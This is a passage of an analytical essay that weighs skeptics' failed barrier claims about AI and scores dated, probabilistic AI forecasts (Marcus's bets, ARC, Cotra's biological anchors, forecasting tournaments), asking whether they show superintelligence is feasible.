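Dreyfus, a philosopher, began criticising AI in the 1960s. His 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do* put translating ordinary language among the tasks that programs could not handle. The right translation depends on the situation, and he thought people grasp situations through bodies, habits and needs that nobody can write down as rules. Computers now translate well between dozens of languages, so he was wrong about what they could do. But he was right that hand-written rules would do badly, as they did for decades, and today's systems instead use networks that learned from examples. In the 1992 edition he called hand-coded AI a degenerating research programme, in Lakatos's sense. He was more open to neural networks, though he doubted they would generalise as people do without something like a human body.

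Penrose, a physicist, gave a more formal argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Kurt Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. If a mathematician's reasoning followed such rules, Gödel's method would produce a statement that the rules could not prove. Penrose thought the mathematician could still see that it was true. He concluded that mathematical insight is not computation and that no computer could fully simulate even its outward effects. The usual objection is that the statement is true only if the rules are consistent, and mathematicians can't be sure that their own reasoning is consistent.

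If Penrose were right, we might expect mathematics to be especially hard for machines. It has been one of their best fields, as the AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 showed. This doesn't refute his strict argument, because in it he never named a theorem that people could prove and machines could not. For the same reason, we can predict very little from it about what machines will do.

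Landgrebe and Smith made a riskier claim in their 2019 paper *There Is No General AI*, subtitled "Why Turing Machines Cannot Pass the Turing Test". In that test, a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. They argued that computers can only run mathematical models, and that human conversation varies too much and changes too unpredictably for any such model to capture. They allowed that machines might manage conversation in very restricted settings. Their 2022 book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, extended the argument to general AI.

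In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the Turing test with five-minute conversations. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human character, judges picked it as the human 73 percent of the time. Landgrebe and Smith can reply that a longer conversation would expose the machine. Still, chatbots now talk about almost any subject, which is hard to call a restricted setting. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is weak because it assumes that a machine would need an accurate model of the system that produces human speech, when people hold conversations without one.

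John Searle's Chinese room argument, from 1980, is often grouped with these, but it doesn't rule out any behaviour by a machine. Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. The answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet the person understands none of them. Searle inferred that a computer doesn't understand anything merely by running a program. Because he assumed perfect behaviour from the start, no achievement by a language model could refute the argument. A machine could meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which concerns performance, and still understand nothing in Searle's sense.

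### LeCun on what text leaves out

LeCun has never doubted that machines will surpass people. In a podcast interview in January 2022, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said they would eventually do so in every domain where humans are intelligent. He objected to learning from text alone. Everybody knows that an object on a table will move when someone pushes the table, but LeCun said, "There's no text in the world, I believe, that explains this." He concluded that even a "GPT 5000" would never learn it.

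By 2023 language models were answering the question correctly. They also did well when people changed the objects and surfaces, which suggests they were not just repeating the interview. The model behind the first version of ChatGPT had learned only from text, so images can't explain the result. Billions of sentences about spilled drinks and moving furniture evidently contain enough clues about what happens to things on tables, even if no single sentence explains it.

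In 2023, LeCun made a more general argument using the same arithmetic as janus's example of a task that one bad token ruins. If each token has a 1 percent chance of taking the answer off course beyond recovery, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct only about 0.004 percent of the time. LeCun thought this flaw would doom models that generate text one token at a time. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that the model cannot recover from them. Models trained with reinforcement learning often notice a mistake and go back, and they now reach correct answers after tens of thousands of tokens of reasoning.

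His claims about the physical world have held up much better. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* records his complaint that machines can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can, or learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher as easily as a ten-year-old. Nothing had contradicted the dishwasher claim by late 2026. Driverless taxis exist, but they took years of engineering and far more than 20 hours of driving data. However, his complaint is about how efficiently machines learn, and a machine that needed a thousand times as much practice as a person could still end up better than any person.

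LeCun has not softened his position since. According to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he told an audience in April that systems built to manipulate language are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", and he dismissed the idea that they would reach human-level intelligence. At the very best, he said, people might be convinced within five years, by 2031, that they were on a good path towards it, by which he meant systems that predict the consequences of their actions.

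### Marcus's lists and bets

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has made more forecasts with dates attached than any other critic of language models. His essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, a year before GPT-4. The title was wrong as a general description of the next four years. He also argued that neural networks needed to be combined with symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules and facts, and that argument has held up better.

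In *Math is hard*, Marcus (2023) claimed more narrowly that language models didn't truly understand multiplication, however much data developers trained them on. His example was a network with 2 billion parameters that still made mistakes after researchers trained it on 50 million arithmetic examples. He remarked that a 70 percent success rate would be great for basketball free throws but is terrible for multiplication, where 47,323 × 19,223 is always 909,690,029. Models that write out their working now solve problems of that size reliably, and they can also pass them to a calculator. No test score could count against the claim if a defender says that these models still don't "truly understand" what they are doing.

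Marcus has done well against the most extravagant forecasts. In 2024 Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus rejected this in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, and an investor offered to raise the bet to $10 million. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the breadth of a human mind. Marcus was right, since no machine beat everyone at everything by the end of 2025. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) had also challenged Musk's forecast of AGI by 2029 in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*.

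By his own count, Marcus got 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for 2025 right. He counted among them that AGI would not arrive, that models would still make things up and that software agents would remain unreliable. Such forecasts are safer than they sound, because most problems that exist at the start of a year still exist at the end. But he deserves some credit for the AGI forecast, because many prominent people had predicted otherwise. For 2026, he forecast that AGI would again not arrive and that companies would demonstrate household robots but turn very few into products.

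His most informative forecast is a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, listed ten tasks. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027:

1. follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
2. answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text;
3. write accurate, engaging short biographies and obituaries;
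4. learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours;
5. write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
6. write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description;
7. write Pulitzer-calibre books;
8. write Oscar-calibre screenplays;
9. make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries;
10. turn written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

Tasks 7 to 9 allow little or no human help. The tasks exclude robotics, and a panel of judges will decide whether each was feasible with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work.

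Brundage will donate $20,000 if he loses, and Marcus will donate $2,000 if he does. At those stakes, Brundage breaks even with a 20,000 ÷ 22,000, or about 91 percent, chance of winning. Marcus needs only about a 9 percent chance, so his accepting the bet is weak evidence of what he expects, as both men point out.

The threshold matters even more than the odds. Marcus wins unless AI does at least eight of the ten tasks, so he would win against an AI that did everything on the list except the prize-calibre books, screenplays and discoveries. That result would be poor evidence that AI had stalled. The threshold helps explain why forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* favoured him while expecting AI to do several of the tasks by 2030. At the end of 2025, Marcus said that no system had done more than four of the ten, and "maybe" none. The bet is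 still open.

### Chollet's moving test

Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so a test of it should use tasks that nobody could have practised. People found most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-3 solved none.

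In December 2024 OpenAI's model o3 scored 76 percent, and 88 percent when it used far more computation. Chollet called this an important advance but said o3 was not AGI, because it still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, to bring its score below 30 percent. This risky forecast was correct. After the new puzzles came out in March 2025, the version of o3 that OpenAI released to the public scored about 3 percent on them, which showed that much of its skill at the old puzzles had not carried over.

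*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the ARC-AGI-2 contest rose from 24 percent in 2025 to 91 percent in 2026, and that four teams scored above 85 percent. By then Chollet and his colleagues had launched a third version, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* explains that the earlier puzzles measured passive reasoning, whereas ARC-AGI-3 requires an AI agent to adapt to an unfamiliar interactive environment. The agent has to explore a game with no stated rules or goal.

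Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it can use and what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with a standard harness, which lets the model carry forward notes it selects. It scored 99.9 percent with an adapter for OpenAI's own system, according to EconoTimes (2026).

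Chollet said in 2024 that AGI would have arrived when people could no longer invent tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. That standard requires new tasks, and each set gave AI developers another chance to prove him wrong. None of the changes to his test was ad hoc₁ in Zahar's terms. But the first version held for about five years, the second for less than two, and the third for about half a year if we count results from the more generous harnesses. If a fourth falls even faster, inventing new puzzles will start to look like a degenerating programme.

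### Brooks and Allen on how long things take

In 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and Mark Greaves replied to Ray Kurzweil's forecast of a technological singularity by 2045. *The Singularity Isn't Near* argued that machines would need a deep scientific understanding of human cognition before they could match it. Allen and Greaves thought progress toward that understanding would slow because the brain looks more complicated the more we learn about it. They expected people still to be wondering at the end of the century whether the singularity was near. Their prediction about timing could still prove right, but their reason for it looks much weaker because language models have gained broad abilities without any detailed theory of the brain. Bostrom's 1998 forecast about neuroscience rested on much the same mistake.

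Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuum cleaners, has kept the most careful record. In *My Dated Predictions* (2018), he gave dates for advances in AI, driverless cars and spaceflight, and promised to score them every January until 2050. Some are the earliest dates he thought an advance could happen, and others are the latest.

Rodney Brooks forecast that the "next big thing" in AI after deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and that people had already published papers about it. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) counts language models as that next big thing. They took off in 2023, and the paper that introduced the transformer came out in 2017. Brooks admits that he had no idea it would be language models and that he later guessed a mix of neural and symbolic methods. This is a respectable forecast about the pace of research,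 but almost any popular new technique would have satisfied it, and language models are themselves a form of deep learning. Brooks also didn't recognise the next big thing immediately. Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023) quotes him as saying that people were wrong to see ChatGPT as a sign that everything had changed.

Brooks has mostly been right about robots, though sometimes too hopeful. He predicted that nobody would demonstrate a robot able to get around almost any American home before 2026, and in January he found that nobody had. He had also expected conversational agents with long-term context to be in wide use by 2025, but in January he judged that too optimistic because language models lacked a proper memory of earlier events. That verdict is debatable, since chatbots can now store notes about past conversations, but he wanted an agent that follows how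 a person's life unfolds.

In the summer, Brooks (2026) declared two more of his robot forecasts correct ahead of their deadline in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. He had predicted that robots would not be giving elderly people several kinds of physical help, or carrying parcels from a van into a house, before 2028. He had seen too little progress on either to expect a surprise in the next 18 months. His remaining AI forecasts run to 2048, the earliest date he gave for a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog. He doesn't expect any robot before 2050 to understand people as a six-year-old does.

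Brooks also has a category called "hemming and hawing", for things that seem to have arrived early but are not what people promised. His main example is driverless taxis, because remote workers still help the cars when they get stuck. A category like this could excuse almost any failed forecast, but Brooks gives checkable reasons for using it. He also made one of his own forecasts easier to disprove. He had predicted that no driverless taxi service would reach 50 large American cities before 2028, and he now counts services that use remote helpers. He still expects to be right.

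Most of these successful forecasts were that something would not happen before a certain date. Such forecasts are less impressive when the date is very early, but many companies were promising these robots sooner. Brooks was more accurate than the companies because he assumed that deployment would be slow. Nothing in his record suggests that superintelligence is impossible, and a machine could be far better than people at science but still unable to get a wheelchair user out of the bath.

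### Do hybrid systems vindicate the critics?

When language models pass a test that critics expected them to fail, the critics often attribute the success to something else. The headline of a February 2025 commentary by Marcus, listed on Fortune's *Gary Marcus* page, included the claim that "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". Current systems add reinforcement learning, search, calculators, programming tools and proof checkers to the original method, which Marcus sees as a move towards the hybrids he recommended.

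In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) applied this reply to the most famous result of the year. He called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing", but noted that a gifted mathematician had guided the model for months. The mathematician and the model had also relied on Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, and on its library of over two million lines of mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing similar. He compared the result to Deep Blue's victory at chess, which did not lead to much else.

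Marcus's reply isn't ad hoc, because he had argued for hybrids for many years. He also says he predicted in 2024 that verification-based methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and that looks right. He deserves credit, too, for disagreeing with anyone who thought that predicting text at larger scale would be enough. We gave the text-only scaling hypothesis very little credit for the gains since 2024, so we can't blame critics for saying that developers needed something more.

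The term "hybrid" can cover too much. If a language model with a calculator counts as a hybrid, so does a mathematician with a calculator. Marcus can leave the symbolic part open, much as Amodei left open the choice of training objective. To test Marcus's claim, we need to ask which component supplies the ability.

Lean can reject a bad proof, but coming up with a good one was mainly the work of the model and the mathematician. The language models that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary language without a proof checker. So models can do difficult mathematics without a checker, though one is useful, especially for a very long proof.

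The harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 raise the same question. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the improvement to letting GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress a long history. Those settings help the model remember what it has done, but they don't contain hand-written rules for solving the games. NVIDIA (2026) reports a larger effect from its own agent system, which raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30 percent to 100 percent. The company was promoting that system, but the gap shows that a model's score alone can badly understate what people can build with it. The gap doesn't show that the model was unimportant, which could be tested by putting a much weaker model into the same system.

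The clearest evidence for a symbolic contribution comes from a small project. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that searches for short rules to explain the examples in each puzzle. It solved 13 percent of a public set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, at a cost of $0.000035 each. Combined with the best neural entry from the previous year's contest, it reached 31.5 percent on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone. Faisal also credits symbolic reasoning for part of the progress in the 2026 contest. Marcus is right that symbolic methods can help, but the evidence doesn't support the stronger view that networks are hopeless at reasoning without them.

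LeCun, whom Gamble quotes in *AI for the Real World*, has a different explanation. He says that language models do well in certain domains because manipulating symbols is "kind of the substrate of reasoning" there, but that they are "just never going to get there" on everyday common sense and planning. This explains why mathematics has gone better than housework, and it makes a new prediction, so it isn't ad hoc₁. But it is a retreat from his earlier claim about the table, which also concerned everyday common sense.

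Critics also reply that a passed test doesn't show general intelligence. They are right, as the collapse of o3's score on ARC-AGI-2 illustrates. The comparison with Deep Blue is less persuasive, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude also writes software, translates and explains tax law. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote more cautiously that another mathematics system could be a "legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean and artificial training data with no generality at all, and that OpenAI had not disclosed enough to tell. That response is fair if critics say which further test would settle the matter. Marcus did so in his bet, where he agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality.

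### Skeptics who changed their minds

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter speculated in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that no program made only for chess would beat everyone, but Deep Blue proved him wrong. In 2022 he called GPT-3 clueless because it gave confident answers to absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. A year later, after GPT-4's release, he said in an interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing. He had thought a machine would need a mind organised much more like a human's to do what these models did, and he had expected it to take far longer.

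In 2025 Chollet said that he had shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, because models had begun to adapt to problems they had not seen before. His reason fits his own theory, since he had designed ARC to measure that ability. He did not conclude that scaling up text prediction had been enough.

Marcus says some believers have become more skeptical, and names Sutskever and Sutton as having voiced concerns. Sutskever did become more doubtful about scaling, but Sutton had never recommended language models, and neither has given up on superintelligence.

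### What a failed barrier claim shows

A barrier claim that fails removes one rival to the feasibility premise and leaves the weaker rivals standing. Suppose somebody gives a 50 percent probability to the feasibility premise, 20 percent to a barrier at open-ended conversation, and 30 percent to a barrier somewhere further on. A machine then passes the first barrier, as the other two hypotheses both allowed. The 20 percent disappears, and the remaining probabilities become

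50 ÷ 80 = 62.5 percent and 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5 percent.

The feasibility premise is now more probable, but its odds against the later barrier are still five to three. If the person had never taken the first barrier seriously, the premise's probability would barely have risen. So refuting the most confident skeptic is often less informative than it feels.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument applied to all computers, so its failure on conversation directly supports the feasibility premise. LeCun's argument concerned learning from text, and he already believed that machines would surpass people. If language models had failed his test with the table, he would have kept that belief and recommended a different route. Their success mainly supports the claim that this route can go further than he thought.

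## Forecasts that gave probabilities

Many early forecasts were in ordinary words, so people can argue afterwards about what the forecaster meant. These arguments are harder to settle because people who know the outcome tend to remember having expected it. A probability written down beforehand records how likely the forecaster thought an event was, and a well-written question defines what counts as the event.

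Probabilities also let us compare two forecasters with a likelihood ratio. Suppose Anna gives an event a 30 percent chance and Ben gives it 10 percent. If it happens, the ratio is 30 ÷ 10 = 3 in Anna's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 90 ÷ 70, or about 1.3, in Ben's favour. Anna gains a lot when she is right about something unlikely, but if her probabilities are usually too high, her small losses add up. Someone who only remembers being optimistic isn't penalised for the times that optimism was wrong.

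### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments. They answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and the organisers rewarded them for accuracy and for giving reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Participants could change their forecasts until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

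By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. MATH consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, MMLU is the multiple-choice exam on which Chinchilla beat Gopher, and QuALITY tests understanding of long passages.

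| Result | Experts | Superforecasters | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

On average, the experts gave these results 24.6 percent and the superforecasters 9.7 percent. If the four questions were independent, we could multiply the ratios:

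2.3 × 3.5 × 2.2 × 3.7 ≈ 65.

That would be strong evidence for the experts' view of AI over the superforecasters' if the questions were independent, but they were far from it. The same language models took all of these tests, and whatever made them better at MATH also helped at the Olympiad. Underestimating language models in general would have been enough to make somebody wrong on all four questions.

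Suppose everybody thought Olympiad gold would come only if the other three results came too. Then the probability of all four would equal the probability of gold, and the combined ratio would be 8.6 ÷ 2.3, or about 3.7. The true figure depends on how closely each group thought the results were connected, which we don't know, but it is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

Even a ratio of 4 may not reflect insight into AI. The experts also expected more than the superforecasters from climate technology, which made them less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, when the experts had forecast 0.60 million and the superforecasters 0.32 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot from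 technology, and this happened to make them more accurate about AI.

Over all the resolved questions, experts working in their own fields and superforecasters were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. The experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public. Yet individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The rules benefited from the many questions about unlikely events and slow-moving quantities. Even so, someone with no theory of intelligence could have matched the typical participant by extending current trends.

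The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk, so doing well on these questions gives little reason to trust a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. The next large set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The experts put the chance at 9 percent and the superforecasters at 1 percent, so the ratio will be 9 in the experts' favour if he does and 99 ÷ 91, or about 1.1, in the superforecasters' favour if he doesn't.

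### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky had made a forecast about the Olympiad a year before the tournament, in an exchange with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. They disagreed about how smoothly AI would progress and looked for an event on which their probabilities clearly differed. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) records their forecasts. Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would win gold at one of the Olympiads from 2022 to 2025, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16 percent chance that an AI would be able to win gold by the end of 2025.

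Christiano treated Yudkowsky's figure as exactly 16 percent, against his own 8 percent, and worked out the stakes in bits, with no money involved. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2. Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit if an AI won, and Christiano would gain log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit, if none did.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced a model that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Alexander Wei, an OpenAI researcher quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said that OpenAI's model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two 4.5-hour sessions and no tools or internet. Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

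Yudkowsky deserves the bit, but he also thought gold was unlikely. He could have claimed more if he had given a higher probability, as Christiano had invited him to do.

Gold was also a noisy test. In some years four solved problems are enough, and an AI had four years to get lucky. A commenter on Christiano's post who had helped judge a similar contest noted that a program specialised in grinding through geometry and certain kinds of equation might win without being good at much else. The AI that won gold wasn't such a program, since Wei described it as a general reasoning model, but luck did help. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five problems it solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was far harder.

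The medal is therefore weak evidence of how much AI improved in the months before July 2025, but stronger evidence of how much it improved since 2021, when the two men made their forecasts. Christiano's more confident prediction, that the hardest problems would stay out of reach, was right.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published the most detailed forecast of the period in 2020. She wanted to know when people could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated how much compute this would take with 2020 methods, how quickly developers' available compute would grow, and how quickly better algorithms would reduce the amount needed.

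Cotra based her estimates of the required compute on biology. One started from the brain's computing power, much as Moravec's had. The largest counted all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. She weighted and combined these estimates, or anchors. Her median date was about 2050, with a 15 percent chance by 2036.

In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT, she moved her median to about 2040 and gave a probability of 15 percent by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. She attributed most of the change to further thought and conversation rather than to events. She had decided that AI able to automate most AI research would be enough to meet her target, because it could soon produce the rest. The earlier date came partly from this easier target, so we shouldn't count the whole ten years as a response to evidence.

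Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compared Cotra's forecast with the record. She had been close on the growth of spending and the falling price of compute, and she was right that computing power would drive much of the progress. Her big mistake was to assume that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, when they actually improved by about 200 percent a year.

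Effective compute is the amount of compute multiplied by how efficiently developers use it. Cotra's assumptions had it growing 3.6-fold a year, whereas it grew 10.7-fold. Over five years, the difference is between

3.6⁵ ≈ 600 and 10.7⁵ ≈ 140,000.

According to Alexander, the model covers a gap of roughly twelve factors of ten. At constant growth of 3.6-fold a year, closing it takes about 22 years (12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6). At 10.7-fold, it takes about 12 years. Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which included AI speeding up its own development, gave 2043, or 2030 with the corrected growth rates.

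Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on a study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, an efficiency gain of about 70 percent a year. She then lowered the figure because she thought narrow benchmarks might improve faster than general abilities. Later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, where researchers have already made the obvious improvements, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had warned that she had worked on this part of the model least.

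Some readers suspect that Cotra started from a respectable date, and that if she had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date. With so many free parameters, one can't rule this out. Alexander finds it less likely after looking into the details, because the study she used for that figure was almost the only one available and most of her other assumptions held up. I think he is right. The forecast is also more useful than most because Cotra published a value for each parameter, so critics can find the one that was wrong.

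But the corrected date of 2030 comes from putting measurements from after 2020 into the model, so it accommodates them and isn't a successful prediction. The original date of 2050 is still far off, so it hasn't failed. Alexander calls it implausible because most of the people he follows now expect AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, but he is comparing one forecast with others.

Other forecasters still give dates close to Cotra's original one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from that spring. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms 90 percent of professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave AGI an 80 percent chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it arrived, expected it in 2050. The superforecasters' median date was 2047.

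Yudkowsky argued that the biological anchors were worthless and that some new approach would probably make the calculation obsolete before 2050. No such approach has appeared, though his belief that AI would arrive sooner looks right so far. nostalgebraist complained that the elaborate model depended on one or two doubtful numbers. He mostly meant the growth of computing power, but also mentioned algorithms, almost as an aside.

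### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Later forecasters had seen ChatGPT and knew how quickly models were improving. The AI Digest collected forecasts of 2025 AI progress from 421 people around the start of that year. They were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with what happened.

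| Question | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

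These forecasters predicted benchmark scores well but expected only about half the actual revenue. Those who thought human-level machines would arrive by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later. A forecaster can therefore predict next year's test scores well and still expect AGI much too early or much too late.

The experts and superforecasters in the spring 2026 survey were more cautious. They forecast the length of the longest software tasks an AI could complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert needs. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, the evaluation group METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute notes.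 That was almost all the progress both groups had expected by the end of the year.

AI results in mathematics surprised forecasters again in 2026. The year before, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) had asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, famous mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. The median expert gave a 60 percent chance by 2040. For 2030, the experts gave 20.4 percent and the superforecasters 20.5 percent.

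Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that events quickly overtook these forecasts. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. The Riemann proof by Levent Alpöge and Claude followed in November, and independent mathematicians confirmed its 17 million lines of Lean with several checking programs.

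Events with a 20 percent chance happen one time in five, so this doesn't show that the panel was careless. It doesn't favour either group, because their probabilities were almost the same. The probabilities also reflect expectations about when a solution would be formally accepted, as well as expectations about AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a problem counted as solved only once the Clay Institute accepted the solution, which it won't do until at least two years after publication. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the title, gave 2 percent for 2027, mainly because of this rule, and 40 percent for 2030. The 2027 question will probably resolve as "no", as he expected, even though AI has already done the mathematics.

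Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) was stricter, requiring the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. Its 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035. The Riemann proof wouldn't qualify, because Alpöge guided the work.

### Pace and feasibility

All these forecasts were mainly about pace. The superforecasters who gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning Olympiad gold by mid-2025 also thought, in the same tournament, that advanced AI was as likely as not to arrive by 2060. They were wrong about how soon AI would master competition mathematics, but their forecasts didn't reject the feasibility premise, and neither did Christiano's or Yudkowsky's.

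Fast progress can still support the premise indirectly. Christiano wrote beforehand that an Olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 to 40 percent, which amounts to a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose he had divided the other 75 percent into 65 for a later date and 10 for never. If the medal was twice as likely in a world where transformative AI arrives by 2040 as in either of the others, the weights become 50, 65 and 10, and the new probabilities are

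50 ÷ 125 = 40 percent, 65 ÷ 125 = 52 percent and 10 ÷ 125 = 8 percent.

His probability for 2040 rises by 15 points, but his probability that people will ever build transformative AI rises only from 90 to 92 percent. Most of the gain therefore comes from probability he had assigned to later dates, rather than to its never happening. The effect would be larger for somebody who began with serious doubts about feasibility, especially doubts about the abilities that the Olympiad tests.

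## The argument that language models corroborate the premise

The argument is that AI would probably have run into a barrier by now if people could not build a superintelligence. Language models have instead passed the barriers that skeptics named, so the feasibility premise is more probable than it was in 2020.

The argument requires only a likelihood ratio above 1 in the premise's favour, so the premise need not have implied language models. A ratio of 1.1 would give only slight support.

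### Would a false premise have produced a barrier?

The premise would be false if something stopped machines well below human ability, at about human ability, or slightly above it. In the last case, machines might become a little better than the best people but never smart enough to meet Bostrom's definition, and language models could still have improved from 2020 to 2026 exactly as they did. Their progress is therefore strong evidence against a low barrier but almost no evidence against one they haven't reached.

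The obstacle could also be the amount of compute required, since the premise is about what people could build with means they could foreseeably have. If each further gain in ability took vastly more compute, AI progress would slow gradually, and nobody could identify a particular point that it had failed to pass.

The premise also did not make the success of language models very likely. Yudkowsky accepted the premise, but in 2008 he would presumably have thought it unlikely that a network trained on text would write working software by 2026. That success is still evidence for the premise if someone who rejected the premise should have thought it even less likely.

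### Mathematics in 2026

In conversation and school-level reasoning, language models have overcome most of the barriers that people said would stop them. Mathematical research is a better test of whether they can go beyond what people already know. Nobody has written down the solution to an open problem, so a model can't have memorised it.

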